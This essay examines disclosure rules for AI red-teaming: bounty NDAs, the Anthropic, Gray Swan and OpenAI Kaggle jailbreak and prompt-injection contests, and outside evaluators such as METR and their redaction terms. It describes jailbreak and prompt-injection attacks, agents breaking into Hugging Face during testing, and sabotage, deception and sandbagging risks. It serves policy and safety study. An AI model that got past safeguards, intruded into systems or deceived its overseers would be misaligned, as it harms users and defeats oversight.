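Non-disclosure agreements make sense for the test questions. Anthropic and OpenAI run continuing programs, and if they published their questions, people could prepare attacks that worked only on those questions. The companies could no longer tell whether a jailbreak was universal. A published list might also show people who want to misuse a model what is worth asking.

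Keeping the questions secret makes the results harder to interpret. In Anthropic's test, only four reports included a successful jailbreak for the hardest question, while more than thirty did for the easiest, so one or two hard questions can be enough to prevent a universal jailbreak. When OpenAI cut the number of questions from ten to five, outsiders could not tell whether the challenge had become easier. An independent biologist could read the questions and publish an opinion on their difficulty without revealing them.

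A jailbreak that still works on a public model should also be kept from the public, especially if it unlocks answers about biological weapons. But it should not be kept from everyone, because the same technique may work on another company's model and the developer who receives the report might not pass it on. A participant who discovered that a Claude jailbreak also worked on GPT-5.6 would need Anthropic's permission to warn OpenAI, and OpenAI's NDA would presumably prevent a participant in its program from warning Anthropic. Neither company's public terms make an exception for warning another developer or a government body such as Britain's AI Security Institute. An exception would add little risk if the recipient had also agreed to keep the jailbreak secret.

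The case for secrecy weakens after a developer fixes a jailbreak, but it does not disappear. Variants may still work on the same model or on other developers' models. Any dangerous output also stays dangerous, although the developer could redact it and release the rest. These are reasons to withhold the exact wording for some time, perhaps a long time.

They are not good reasons to forbid a general description. When Anthropic introduced its newer classifiers, it described two broad types of attack that had worked on the old ones, with an example of each. It evidently thought that describing a weakness it had addressed could teach readers something without endangering users. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want researchers to have much the same freedom after a fix. Under Anthropic's terms, a participant needs permission even for a summary. The company may often grant permission, but it does not say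 on what grounds it would refuse.

Publishing a success rate reveals neither the attack nor the answer. The main risk is that a high rate might draw attackers to a model the developer has not yet fixed, and delaying publication by a few months would remove most of that risk. Sharma and colleagues published a rate for every question without revealing the whole set. OpenAI has published similar information about other testing. In an account of its work with the AI Security Institute in 2025, it reported that the institute had produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, some of which led to product changes and some to policy enforcement.

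I cannot find a good reason to conceal for long whether anyone succeeded at all.

News of a success might encourage others to try, but OpenAI's offer of $50,000 already shows that it considers success possible. Unless OpenAI says whether anyone succeeded, outsiders cannot interpret its silence. Companies usually want to announce a clean result, as Anthropic did, so readers may suspect that OpenAI's rounds went badly. That suspicion could be quite unfair, and OpenAI could settle the question with a one-sentence statement.

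### Fixes without a deadline

An NDA without an end date can also hide a company's delay in fixing a flaw. Such delays led Project Zero to adopt deadlines. The public terms of Anthropic's and OpenAI's bounties set no deadline for a fix. A participant might report a universal jailbreak, collect the reward, and find a year later that it still works, but be unable to tell anyone outside the program.

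People who have not signed a non-disclosure agreement can complain in public. *Anthropic* (2026), an article on the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr, reported in December a security researcher's claim that a jailbreak still worked and that Anthropic was not answering emails about its mistakes. The researcher had described several ways around Claude's safeguards that July. This is one person's account, and Anthropic may see the matter differently. A bounty participant would have needed Anthropic's permission to make the same complaint publicly.

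Anthropic accepts disclosure deadlines for ordinary software flaws and is shortening them. Zorz reported in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) that the company's limit for serious bugs will fall to 30 days in 2027 because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw. Other people can also rediscover a jailbreak, and they have more chances to do so the longer it works.

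The companies would probably reply that a deadline makes sense only when a vendor can finish a patch in time. If fixing a universal jailbreak required new classifiers, a fixed date might force a choice between publishing a working route to weapons information and breaking the rule. They could add that they have every reason to fix flaws they have paid to learn about, and that participants knew the terms when they signed. A researcher who dislikes the terms can test without joining, but gives up the reward and, in Anthropic's case, free access to the model.

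This is a convincing argument against publishing the prompt automatically after 90 days, but it does not justify hiding the delay. After an agreed period, the companies could let a participant state that they had reported a qualifying jailbreak on a certain date, and whether it still worked. The statement would contain no prompt, answer or description of the method, so a misuser would learn very little from it. The company would have to explain why the repair was taking so long, which is most of what a software disclosure deadline achieves.

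## Open competitions and what they publish

In February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack the kind of safeguard it had tested in private the year before. An open competition like this attracts people the organizer has never met, so it cannot rely on trust to keep dangerous findings private. The risk depends largely on what the organizer asks people to attack and when it lets them discuss what they find.

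### Anthropic's public challenge

The challenge ran from February 3 to 10. Participants tried to make a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer eight questions about chemical weapons while classifiers screened the conversation. An automated grader decided whether each answer was detailed enough to pass. On February 5, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do it with a universal jailbreak.

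Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants, one of them a team of two, did so on the last two days. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline. It paid the four a total of $55,000, which was $25,000 more than it had promised.

The 183 active participants in the private test had found no universal jailbreak in two months. People learned from the public challenge that someone could beat this kind of safeguard, roughly how long that took, and who had done it. The different results don't prove that open contests find flaws better, because the tests differed in several ways. Anthropic had since built a more lenient version than the private prototype, and presumably used it in the public challenge. The public challenge also had two fewer questions, and all of them were on one subject.

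The headcounts are not comparable either. In the private test, Anthropic counted people by their attempts, but in the challenge it counted only those who had passed at least one question. On that basis it reported 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats, and it gave the full figures of 13,960 users and more than 800,000 chats in a footnote. About one in 85 participants succeeded by the smaller count, and about one in 3,500 by the full count. *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, published by HackerOne, which helped run the challenge, gives the smaller figure without this explanation.

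Anthropic published a chart of how many people passed each question, the winners' names, and a list of four broad types of successful strategy. It also described the grader's mistakes. Anyone who took part could see the questions, and Willison printed the first on his blog. But Anthropic did not include the winning prompts or Claude's answers in its results, so readers cannot check its judgment that one jailbreak was universal and another only borderline, a distinction worth $20,000.

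Readers might also miss the result altogether. When the challenge opened, The Decoder (2025) accurately reported that nobody in the private test had gotten past all the prototype's defenses. Ten days later, Anthropic announced the universal jailbreak in an update to an existing post, whose summary still begins with the prototype's success.

### The DEF CON, Kaggle and Gray Swan contests

The AI Village, a group that runs events at the DEF CON hacker convention, held public generative AI red-teaming contests there in 2023 and 2024 and announced a third for 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that these and two other competitions produced millions of adversarial interactions. The organizers of two contests in 2025 treated entrants' findings very differently.

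Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a contest with Britain's AI Security Institute from March 8 to April 6, 2025. Entrants attacked AI agents that could use software tools. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, and that more than 62,000 of those attempts succeeded. AI judges gave instant verdicts, which entrants could appeal to a human. Experts from the institute and its US counterpart helped calibrate the AI judges.

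The rules of Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* required entrants to keep their submissions private until 30 days after the contest ended on May 6. The company's general terms give Gray Swan and its partners an irrevocable license to use and share entries for any purpose. Entrants keep their copyright, but they cannot stop the company from publishing their work or require it to do so.

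Three days after the 30 days ended, Gray Swan (2025) published each model's attack success rate but replaced seven names with code names "upon lab request". The ranking names no model from Google or Amazon, although both had models in the contest, so some of the seven were presumably theirs. Several models in the contest were still unreleased, which could explain part of the secrecy. Otherwise it is hard to see how a name beside a success rate of 3% or 4% would have helped an attacker, though it would have helped customers choose between models.

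OpenAI's contest opened on August 5, 2025, on Kaggle, a site for data science competitions, and offered ten prizes of $50,000. The target was gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run on their own computer. The contest page, Sculley, Marks and Howard's *Red‑Teaming Challenge* (2025), invited teams to submit up to five findings each, with the prompts, the outputs and a way to reproduce them. Seven judges, three of them from OpenAI, scored each finding on severity, breadth, novelty, reproducibility and method.

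Teams kept their findings in private datasets only until the August 26 deadline. Some then published everything. Team Unit420 (2025) put its work in the public domain and wrote that this complied with the contest's guidelines. In *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, Durner describes an October workshop where he and other successful entrants presented their work, and links to another team's write-up on Kaggle.

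An undated copy of the contest page lists 5,555 entrants and 207 submissions. MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) gives later figures of more than 5,900 participants and a ranking of over 600, probably teams. It is an announcement by a machine-learning center in Munich whose researcher did well in the contest.

| | Anthropic, February 2025 | Gray Swan, March–April 2025 | OpenAI on Kaggle, August 2025 |
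| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entrants | 13,960, of whom 339 passed a question | Almost 2,000 | Over 5,900 |
| Submissions | Over 800,000 chats | 1.8 million attempts | 207 in an early count, probably over 600 by the end |
| Judging | Automated grader, with Anthropic deciding what was universal | AI judges, with appeals to government experts | Seven people, three from OpenAI |
| Ownership of entries | Separate conditions on HackerOne | Entrants keep copyright; Gray Swan and partners may use and share entries | Public domain, by one team's account of the guidelines |
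| When entrants may publish | Subject to Anthropic's disclosure policy | 30 days after the end | After the deadline |
| What the organizer held back | Winning prompts and Claude's answers | Most attacks, and seven models' names | No redactions planned on the contest page |

### Harmless targets

Gray Swan's agents worked with simulated tools and data. In one scenario, the agent is a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and the entrant has to make it reveal someone else's record. Since the patients are fictional, their records can be published. Zou and colleagues printed the clerk's instructions and the entrant's goal in an appendix. The GPT-4 system card similarly used a leukemia drug as an example that was safe to publish.

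A stand-in makes the output safe to print, but the attack may still be dangerous, because a prompt that works on a fictional clinic's agent might also work on a real one. Full publication is safe only if the attack is harmless too, perhaps because developers have blocked it. Zou and colleagues nonetheless printed several attacks that had worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the most robust models in the contest, without reporting whether Anthropic had fixed the weaknesses. They shortened at least one of the printed attacks.

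Stand-ins are also unsuitable for some tests. Anthropic was testing whether its classifiers would stop useful answers about chemical weapons, and it could not have tested that with a question about a fictional clinic. It had called the ten questions in its private test "non-infohazardous", but it did not say this about the eight public ones. If a detailed answer to any of them would help someone make a weapon, Anthropic was right to withhold it, even though the challenge was public.

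### Models that nobody can recall

Open weights change the argument for a publication delay. When a researcher reports a flaw in ChatGPT, OpenAI can change the model or its filters for every user, but it cannot change the copies of gpt-oss-20b that people have already downloaded. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b under the Apache 2.0 license, which lets people modify and redistribute it, and Infosecurity Magazine noted that it would run on most desktops and laptops with 16 GB of memory. A 90-day wait would give OpenAI time to improve its next model, but people could keep attacking the old one indefinitely.

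This weakens the case for secrecy, since there may be no fix to wait for. People who build products on the model need to know its weaknesses to add their own safeguards. People who want to misuse the model can also search for flaws on their own machines, where nobody will notice or ban them.

But for the same reason, an especially dangerous finding might need to stay secret permanently. Judges in the Kaggle contest gave up to ten points for severity, with the top score reserved for catastrophic harm, and up to ten more for a program that could demonstrate the problem automatically. An entry with full marks on both would have been very dangerous to publish on August 27. The contest page has no exception for such an entry, although OpenAI might have intervened if it had received one.

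OpenAI reduced the danger by choosing safer subjects. The page suggests looking for deception, sabotage, hidden motives and models that behave differently under testing, and it doesn't ask for weapons instructions. Researchers can learn a lot from an example of a model lying about its work, and the example is of very little use to a criminal.

The findings could still have affected OpenAI's other products. Zou and colleagues found that models from the same developer tend to have similar weaknesses, so an attack on gpt-oss-20b might have worked on a model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI could have tested for this before the findings became public, but the contest page doesn't mention such a test. In *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, Weedon (2025) linked the contest to a change in how developers evaluate models alongside rapid product releases.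 OpenAI released this model before the contest, so it could not have withdrawn it even if entrants had found something alarming in the first week.

### Attacks saved for the next test

Gray Swan wanted to reuse its entrants' attacks, so Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 of them for a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. They planned to keep a private leaderboard "to prevent overfitting to known attacks and active misuse". Overfitting here means training a model to resist the attacks in the test, so that it scores well but remains vulnerable to others. The plan is somewhat confusing because they also promise in the paper to release the benchmark publicly.

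Gray Swan was clearer after a later contest, held in late 2025. In that one, 464 people attacked 13 models with prompt injections, such as instructions hidden in an email. Dziemian and colleagues described who would get what:

- The public got the testing software without most of the attacks, plus 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, but on none of the closed models.
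- Each participating developer got the attacks on its own models and on the open-weight ones.
- The AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, got everything.
- Other researchers could ask Gray Swan to run the full benchmark for them.

This is one of the better examples of tiered access. The researchers had rerun 2,679 successful attacks on all the models, so they had evidence about which attacks were safe to release. CAISI, a government body with access to the full data, also published its own summary of the findings, but its staff had helped write the paper, so the summary was not an independent check.

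The arrangement protects Qwen's users less well than others. The 95 public attacks had all worked on Qwen, and Alibaba could not repair copies that people had already downloaded. The added risk was probably small, because anyone with a copy of Qwen could have searched for similar attacks, but it fell on the users of a company that had no author on the paper.

Developers also received less than before. After the spring 2025 contest, Gray Swan gave its co-sponsors the full set of attacks. After the later contest, OpenAI would not have received attacks on Claude through this arrangement, though these were among the ones it most needed to see. The 44 attacks in the benchmark that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the contest, worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Anthropic may have preferred not to show its competitors where Claude was weak. The government institutes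 could pass on warnings, but Dziemian and colleagues do not say whether the institutes would do so.

Overfitting is a good reason to keep a benchmark private while people are using it, but not forever. Dziemian and colleagues argue that security benchmarks go out of date quickly, and they planned to run new contests with new scenarios. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, Gray Swan ran five more between the start of 2026 and August. Gray Swan's *Latest News* announced a further challenge in October, with $300,000 in prizes. Once a new set of attacks has replaced an old one, only the risk of misuse justifies withholding the old set, and Gray Swan could measure that risk by rerunning the old attacks on current models.

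Gray Swan also has a commercial interest. It sells security services to companies, and a large private collection of working attacks must be useful to that business. It told entrants in the rules of the spring contest that it did not train its own defenses on their attacks. That addresses one concern, but outside researchers still depend on Gray Swan to run the full test.

### What a crowd finds

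The main advantage of an open contest is that it can reach talented people whom nobody thought to invite. A few participants contribute a large share of the findings. In the late 2025 contest, Dziemian and colleagues identified five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across several models and scenarios. One person contributed all the attacks in the largest group, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios. An organizer selecting participants by credentials might have left that person out.

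Attack counts can overstate the number of flaws. In Gray Swan's spring contest, entrants earned credit each time they broke a new combination of model and scenario, so they could earn more by reusing a good technique. The top five all finished with 924 successes, which suggests they had run out of eligible targets, and Gray Swan had to rank them by speed. The 62,000 successful attacks therefore represent far fewer separate weaknesses. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact copies but left in attacks that repeated the same strategy because they weren't sure how to remove them fairly.

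OpenAI handled duplicates better. It limited each team to five findings, gave no novelty points for known flaws, and used timestamps to decide who was first. These rules produced less data for statistical analysis but probably more material that a person could read.

The published rates are also hard to interpret without the data. Gray Swan's ranking in May 2025 gave success rates from 1.47% to 6.49%, while the paper in July gave an overall average of 12.7% for the same contest. Gray Swan likely divided by chats in May, and Zou and colleagues by user sessions in July, but readers cannot recalculate either figure. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed. A single success may therefore be partly luck, and one attempt per entry is not enough to measure an attack's reliability.

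### Strangers and leaks

Open contests do little to screen entrants. Gray Swan requires them to be at least 18, limits them to one account each and bars people from five countries, including Russia and Iran. Anthropic had chosen participants for its private test partly by an ethics score. In its public challenge, it let strangers practice getting chemical weapons information, with feedback from a grader when they succeeded. Anthropic pointed out that a real attacker would have no such grader and would have to test the instructions by following them. The grader made the challenge an unfairly hard test of the classifiers, as Anthropic intended, but it could also have confirmed a correct answer for someone who wanted to use that answer.

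The risk was probably acceptable for a one-week contest with eight questions. It would be harder to justify for a permanent contest, or for questions about biological weapons that an expert considered useful to an attacker.

Leaks are difficult to prevent. An entrant who posts an attack during a contest lets others copy it, which spoils the competition and exposes any public product that uses the same model. Gray Swan's stated penalty is disqualification, which is a weak deterrent for someone who doesn't care about the prize. Leaks can also be difficult to detect. In the late 2025 contest, nine people contributed to one of the groups of similar attacks. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that entrants may have arrived at similar attacks because they knew the same published techniques, but some could also have been sharing attacks with each other.

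Entrants in the spring contest had to keep quiet for only 30 days after it ended, whether or not developers had fixed their models. Project Zero's limit is much longer, at 90 days. From May 6, each entrant could apparently post their own attacks, while Gray Swan kept the collection private. These terms were more generous to entrants than the NDAs in private bounties, but they left the secrecy of the benchmark, and the safety of any unfixed model, partly to the discretion of about 2,000 people.

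### The demand for the data

Some jailbreakers want contest organizers to publish everything. The best known is a pseudonymous hacker called Pliny the Liberator, who publishes many of his own jailbreaks. According to the notes for Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI*, a podcast interview with him and a colleague who goes by John V, he sat out Anthropic's $30,000 challenge. He wanted the data to be open and complained of interface bugs, faulty judging and changing goals. The two belong to a collective of 28 hackers that declines work if it cannot release the resulting data.

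Anthropic's results post discusses the judging but not the demand for data. Anthropic found that its grader had refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% on the fourth question. It estimated that 0.26% of all graded submissions would have had a different outcome on a second try. If that is right, the errors probably did not affect many results, though an entrant who disagrees would need the records to prove it.

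The jailbreakers have a fair point about who benefits from these competitions. Almost 14,000 people tried Anthropic's challenge, and four entries won money. Gray Swan paid 161 people for its spring contest. Everyone else was unpaid, while the organizers and sponsoring developers received data that academics and small companies could not see. People who give their time to public safety research might reasonably expect the public to get more detailed results than a chart.

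However, releasing everything from Anthropic's challenge would have meant publishing detailed answers about chemical weapons and working jailbreaks for a safeguard that Anthropic was preparing to use on its products. Gray Swan's two reasons for withholding attacks, misuse and overfitting, also apply to the prompts. According to the notes, Pliny responds that guardrails on models are "security theater" and that open-source models are close behind anyway. Even if he is right about guardrails, correct instructions for making a nerve agent would still be dangerous to publish.

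Anthropic could meet part of the demand by doing what Gray Swan did with the 95 attacks. It could remove Claude's answers, rerun the old prompts on current models from several developers, and release the ones that no longer work on any of those models. Someone would first have to check the prompts for personal information and for dangerous details that participants had typed in. Checking all 800,000 chats would be expensive, but Anthropic could start with the few hundred that decided who won.

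## Contracted testers and outside evaluators

A developer can give a trusted tester much more access than it can give a crowd, such as access to an unreleased model, a model with its safeguards turned off, or internal data. In return, the tester signs a contract that usually gives the developer some control over what the tester may publish. The developer may only have the right to remove trade secrets, or it may be able to block a report altogether.

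### Experts, evaluators and auditors

The simplest arrangement is to hire individual experts. For ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, OpenAI asked a panel of specialists to try biological scenarios of their own on a "helpful-only" model, which is trained to answer any request, however harmful. The specialists scored how much the answers would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) distinguishes this from red teaming, which tests particular safeguards. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* mentions a network of individual experts that the company had set up for red teaming.

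Evaluation organizations use their own methods to test a model before release. For GPT-5, METR, a nonprofit, estimated how long a task the model could complete, and SecureBio tested its knowledge of virology. OpenAI gave outside organizations early versions of the model and some of its own test results. Those working on biology and cybersecurity tested the model with and without safeguards. Several organizations could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, which may reveal that it is underperforming on purpose.

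Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, does similar work. In May 2025 it began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, meeting with the company roughly once a week, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025). OpenAI gave the institute special configurations and non-public resources, and the institute found failures that outside attackers would have found harder to reproduce.

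An auditor checks whether the evidence supports a developer's claims. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models, it trained copies to be as dangerous as it could make them, to estimate the worst a criminal might achieve. Few outsiders had the resources to repeat this, so OpenAI showed outside evaluators its methods and results and asked for recommendations. It later published which ones it had adopted and why it had declined the others. METR published its own account of its recommendations and OpenAI's response in its *Updates*, so readers can compare the two accounts.

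| | Individual experts | Evaluation organizations | Auditors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who sets the scope | Developer picks the subject; experts may write their own scenarios | Developer and organization agree on the risk area; the organization brings its methods | Developer chooses the claims or questions, sometimes after negotiation |
| Usual access | A model, sometimes without safeguards | Early versions, sometimes without safeguards or with chain of thought | Internal reports, data and staff |
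| Who owns the findings | In OpenAI's sample terms, the tester keeps or gets back a right to noncommercial publication | The same | METR publishes its reviews under its own name |
| Who approves publication | OpenAI, in writing | OpenAI, in writing | Developer may redact, and in some cases veto |

### The approval clause in OpenAI's contracts

In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors. This was helpful because the terms are otherwise confidential under one of the excerpted clauses. Assessors may publish noncommercial research from their work if they leave out confidential information and OpenAI approves the text in writing.

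Confidential information includes the output of any model version that OpenAI has not released by the planned publication date. If a tester found a serious failure in an early version and OpenAI fixed it before launch, the tester would still need permission to describe it afterward. Requiring permission is reasonable for a dangerous output, but much less so for an attack's success rate, which would help readers judge how much the later safeguards have to block. OpenAI itself published answers from an unreleased version in the GPT-4 system card.

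Another excerpt, apparently from a different agreement, is less restrictive. The duty of secrecy ends after two years for everything except trade secrets, and researchers may include results from publicly released versions in noncommercial publications. The public terms of the private bounties give no end date for secrecy.

OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and that no payment depends on the results. It gives three examples of reports that passed this review: one on GPT-5 by METR, one on GPT-5 by the security company Irregular, and one on OpenAI's o1 model by Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI systems. But the published clause does not limit OpenAI to those two grounds, so OpenAI could refuse permission to publish because it disliked a conclusion.

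Suppose the library with the detective-novel chatbot had hired its tester under contract. If the library could remove only confidential facts, it could delete borrowers' names from her report but not her conclusion that the rule does not hold. If she needed its approval to publish, it could ask for a milder conclusion and she could not publish her own. Even if the library never asked, she might write a gentler report because she knew it could.

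A developer's accuracy check is harder to classify. The developer may improve the report by correcting a wrong number, but it may also call a harsh interpretation inaccurate. The safest rule would let the developer point out errors and publish a reply, and leave the final wording to the evaluator.

METR has negotiated terms close to this. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR studied whether AI agents might cause harm inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and wrote a private report for each company. The companies could then decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control, according to a copy of METR's announcement in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR stated at the top of the public report that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

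### Five redactions in the Claude Opus 4.6 report

METR has also assessed a developer's redactions. In early 2026, Anthropic wrote a report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might contribute to a catastrophe by acting on its own against people's wishes, and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. On February 11, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted draft with the proposed redactions. METR also read a draft of an internal review and asked for clarification or more information on over two dozen points.

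The public version lacked five passages, and Anthropic gave a reason for each in a footnote. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) judged the cuts by four criteria:

- the general nature and scope of what Anthropic removed;
- whether METR agreed with the reasons given in public;
- whether the cuts struck a fair balance between Anthropic's legitimate interests and the public's interest in transparency;
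- whether any cut mattered to METR's disagreements with the report.

Anthropic attributed four of its five redactions to "intellectual property protection". METR mostly agreed, but noted that one of the four passages contained no intellectual property and was only commercially sensitive. Anthropic attributed the fifth redaction to public safety, and METR would have also cited operational security. METR concluded that releasing any of the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk. It thought Anthropic could have released some of the information in one passage with little downside.

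These corrections are small, but they make the rest more credible. Readers could not see the passages, but someone who had seen them could tell readers that the labels were mostly right, and where they were wrong. METR had done a similar check in October 2025 on Anthropic's first report of this kind, and found the redactions justified on balance.

However, Anthropic privately told METR things that Anthropic left out of the report, and METR did not assess whether they belonged there. Some of this information changed METR's mind. For example, Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was less likely than earlier models to refuse to help with AI safety research. METR wanted to know why, Anthropic explained privately, and METR dropped its objection. Readers know that METR found the explanation satisfactory but not what it was. In other cases METR shared what it had learned, for example that an automated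 check had failed to run on 4% of Anthropic's training environments.

METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, so Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication. METR reworded one point to reveal less about how the scale and training of Opus 4.6 differed from those of its predecessor, and said that none of its major conclusions depended on the omitted detail. Anthropic could also have vetoed the whole review. METR said that the process was still a pilot and that it wanted developers' rights in future reviews to cover only redactions. Anthropic had allowed METR to say publicly that the review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if it had never appeared.

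Anthropic revised its report after reading METR's criticism. METR then reviewed the new version and dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. It published both reviews and listed the dropped objections so readers can see what changed. METR (2026) recommends the earlier review because it covers the report as METR first received it.

The remaining criticism was fairly blunt. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to show that Opus 4.6 could not soon replace a junior researcher, and reported that none of them thought it could. METR pointed out that five had first said this was likely or already possible, and had changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, a May 2026 review of another Anthropic report, went further and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic's rights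 over METR's text evidently did not keep METR from disagreeing with it.

### The terms of the Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes the terms of the investigation in detail.

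OpenAI decided that the investigation would cover June 26 to July 13. On July 29, the two sides agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents had done and why. Six of them closely followed questions in an earlier METR post on how to investigate such incidents, and OpenAI requested the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed. The agreement excluded how the behavior had arisen in training, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. The outside investigation therefore provided little information about whether OpenAI had been careless.

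The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice to look at more data. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI chose by searching for signs of the intrusion. Later they received 1,196 selected by a broader and simpler search. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. Each return visit led them to revise their account substantially, so a report written after the first two days would have been considerably worse.

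They could request data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the model mainly responsible, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyze training data. Their access was unusually deep but incomplete by that standard.

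OpenAI did not pay METR for the work but provided free use of its GPT-5.6 Sol model to analyze the transcripts. The investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 worth. About 5% of the agents under investigation were running on the same model, and Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule out that the model had misled them. A model from another company would have been more independent, but using it might have meant sending OpenAI's confidential data to a competitor.

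OpenAI agreed from the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. When it did, the two sides tried to agree on a description of what was missing. For example, according to a note in the text, OpenAI removed some context about how the main model was trained and used, to protect intellectual property. The investigators also stated at the top that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions. Readers can therefore learn what a cut was about and why it was made, and get some assurance about the rest, without seeing the redacted details.

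The investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI, and a statement about redactions does not reveal such changes. The investigators may have agreed with every suggestion, but a change of emphasis can affect what readers conclude as much as a missing fact can. A short list of these changes, like the one METR published with its second Opus 4.6 review, would help.

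OpenAI wrote in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the outside assessment had informed its analysis. The outside investigators did not see that report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope, so their investigation is not an endorsement of everything OpenAI wrote about the incident.

### Publishing the conclusion without the evidence

Anthropic made much larger cuts in November 2026 to a METR study of how much AI was speeding up AI research at the company. METR used interviews with staff and internal data that Anthropic supplied over about 11 weeks. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Like red teaming, the study raised the problem of publishing conclusions drawn from evidence that a developer wants to keep secret.

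Anthropic could redact any non-public information, while METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

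Much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's own staff disagreed about some of it. Other experts most need to see the data in cases like this. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator thezvi gives METR's range for the speedup as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Anyone judging whether the acceleration will continue needs that analysis more than the speedup estimate.

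Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended them more fully in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might also show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was concerned about. He accepted that the redactions make it "harder for others to check METR's work".

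The safety argument for secrecy is serious. If a particular method had doubled Anthropic's speed, other developers would probably copy it, so people who worry about the pace of AI would have reason to keep it quiet. But the secret is also worth a lot of money, and Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public later that month, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. OpenAI had cited the same two motives for withholding technical details of GPT-4. METR could help readers by applying its criteria from the Opus 4.6 review to each group of cuts, as it did when it found that one "intellectual property" passage contained none.

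METR had also found a problem in the unredacted text of Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026, where Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

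The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it left out the doubt, and only someone who had read both versions could have noticed the omission. Anthropic nevertheless allowed METR to publish the comparison. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also said that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

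In both November reports, Anthropic controlled the facts but not the conclusions, which is much better than controlling both. But readers who see a conclusion without its evidence have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, and still cannot check it themselves.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down, and the company committed to hosting outside evaluators on its premises. On October 15 it announced that it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space, and access to internal systems broadly comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR may publish assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic may make only limited redactions, for example of customer data,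 privileged information and certain details of model architecture.

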